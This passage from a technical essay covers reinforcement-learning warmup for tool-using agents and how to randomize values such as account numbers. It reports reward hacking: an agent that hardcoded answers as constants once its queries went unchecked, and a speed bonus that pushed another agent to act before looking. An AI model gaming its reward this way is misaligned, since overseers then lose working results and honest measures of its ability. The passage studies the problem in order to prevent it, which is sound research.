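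A shorter warmup is a compromise, but published evidence gives only rough limits on its length. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling*, a model that began reinforcement learning from a very early checkpoint earned no reward, while Chu and colleagues could not repair a model after a very long warmup. A sensible point to stop is once the agent succeeds often enough to give GRPO useful comparisons.

Nobody appears to have measured whether stopping there leaves fewer memorized values. It may not, because the format of the `export` call and the number A-1042 both appear in every demonstration, and a model may learn them at about the same speed. Even removing the warmup would not stop the agent from learning values from a fixed environment.

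### A warmup that uses no demonstrations

The agent can also practice in environments unrelated to its eventual task. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that analyze data. Its software applies a random sequence of valid operations to a database, such as filtering rows, joining tables and taking an average. The agent gets the database and the final result, and GRPO trains it to write a query that produces that result. The tasks need no demonstrations and don't have to match questions a person would ask.

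An agent could cheat by writing a query that simply prints the result it was shown. The researchers prevent this by running the query on altered copies of the database that the agent never sees. Each copy lacks 30 percent of the rows in all but the smallest tables, and in some tasks the measurements also change. The reward is

R = (1 + 0.5 · (1 − t / t_max)) · minₖ mₖ

where mₖ measures how closely the agent's query agrees with the original operations on copy k, t is the number of turns the agent took, and t_max is the limit. Because the formula takes the lowest agreement, a query has to work on every copy.

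Without the copies, the agent stopped querying the database and hardcoded all of its answers as constants. It scored 16.8 on 208 held-out practice tasks, compared with 28.1 for the untrained model and 46.1 for the agent trained with copies. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to hardcode a constant instead of using the procedure that should produce it, and that scoring the answer where the values have changed can prevent this. However, the constants came from the current prompt, not from memory of earlier training.

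The practice material contained 112 databases and 398 separate tables and excluded the benchmarks' evaluation databases. Both the warmed-up model and an ordinary copy then received reinforcement learning on the target tasks. Averaged over different amounts of training data, the warmup improved accuracy by 9.6 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and 9.3 percent for a 9-billion-parameter one. The ordinary copy needed 8 to 32 times as many labels to match the accuracy that the warmed-up model reached at its smallest training budget.

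This approach removes the teacher whose account number the agent might copy, and with hundreds of databases, memorizing any single value is of little use. But it has limits for the export agent. The untrained model could already solve some practice tasks, so the method may not work for a model that cannot yet form a valid tool call. The altered copies also leave identifiers unchanged, which the export agent would need to see vary. The formula also rewards finishing in fewer turns, and Normann and colleagues found signs that a similar bonus encouraged their agent to act before looking.

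### How to randomize a value

These studies suggest several rules for randomizing a value, but few experiments tested the rules themselves.

| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the value consistent within an episode | Inferred | *Wayfinder* did this but did not test the alternative |
| Let the agent discover the value | Partly tested | False records sharply lowered *Wayfinder*'s score |
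| Leave true conventions alone | Inferred | Normann and colleagues did this without a comparison |
| Use many values | Partly tested | More training companies went with less benefit from shuffling in *Wayfinder* |
| Vary demonstrations before the habit forms | Partly tested | Varied prompts prevented a habit in Lin and colleagues' games, but nobody compared early and late variation |

Consistency means that if `list_accounts()` returns B-7719, then `export`, the log files and every later reply must use B-7719 too. Otherwise the agent could read the number correctly and still fail. Some things can safely change during an episode, such as the order of search results in Zhou and colleagues' video study, because the agent doesn't have to carry them from one step to the next.

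Developers also have to decide whether all the rollouts in a GRPO group get the same number. *Wayfinder* shuffles its identifiers separately for each rollout, and a calculation suggests that this would help the export agent too. Suppose the agent reads the number 1 percent of the time and otherwise writes A-1042, and the developers draw from 20 numbers that include A-1042. About 7 percent of groups of eight contain both successes and failures if each group shares one number, compared with about 39 percent if each rollout gets its own, mostly because A-1042 is sometimes correct by luck.

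Those lucky successes can help the model learn to read the reply. Suppose all eight rollouts write A-1042 and one of them succeeds. The advantages add up to zero, so the update doesn't push the model overall towards writing A-1042 whatever the reply contains. It does push the model towards writing A-1042 when the reply contains it and away from writing it when the reply contains another number, which is a first step towards reading. This assumes rollouts of similar length and no clipping, and no experiment has tested it. If it holds, keeping A-1042 in the pool at a low rate may be better than removing it completely.

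The correct value has to appear somewhere the agent can look, and the teacher must look there in the demonstrations, or the warmup will leave an imitation gap. The value should also not be predictable from another detail that always accompanies it, such as a server name.

Developers should randomize only spurious details, such as account numbers and output directories, and leave standard paths such as `/usr/bin` unchanged. They should check settings such as `region` one at a time, because some just happen to have one value in the sandbox, while others have only one legal value.

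Where possible, developers should vary the values in the demonstrations before the warmup starts, so that the agent doesn't memorize them, and keep varying them during reinforcement learning. If the agent has already memorized A-1042, repeating the warmup with edited demonstrations may be easier than waiting for the agent to learn the lookup through reinforcement learning.
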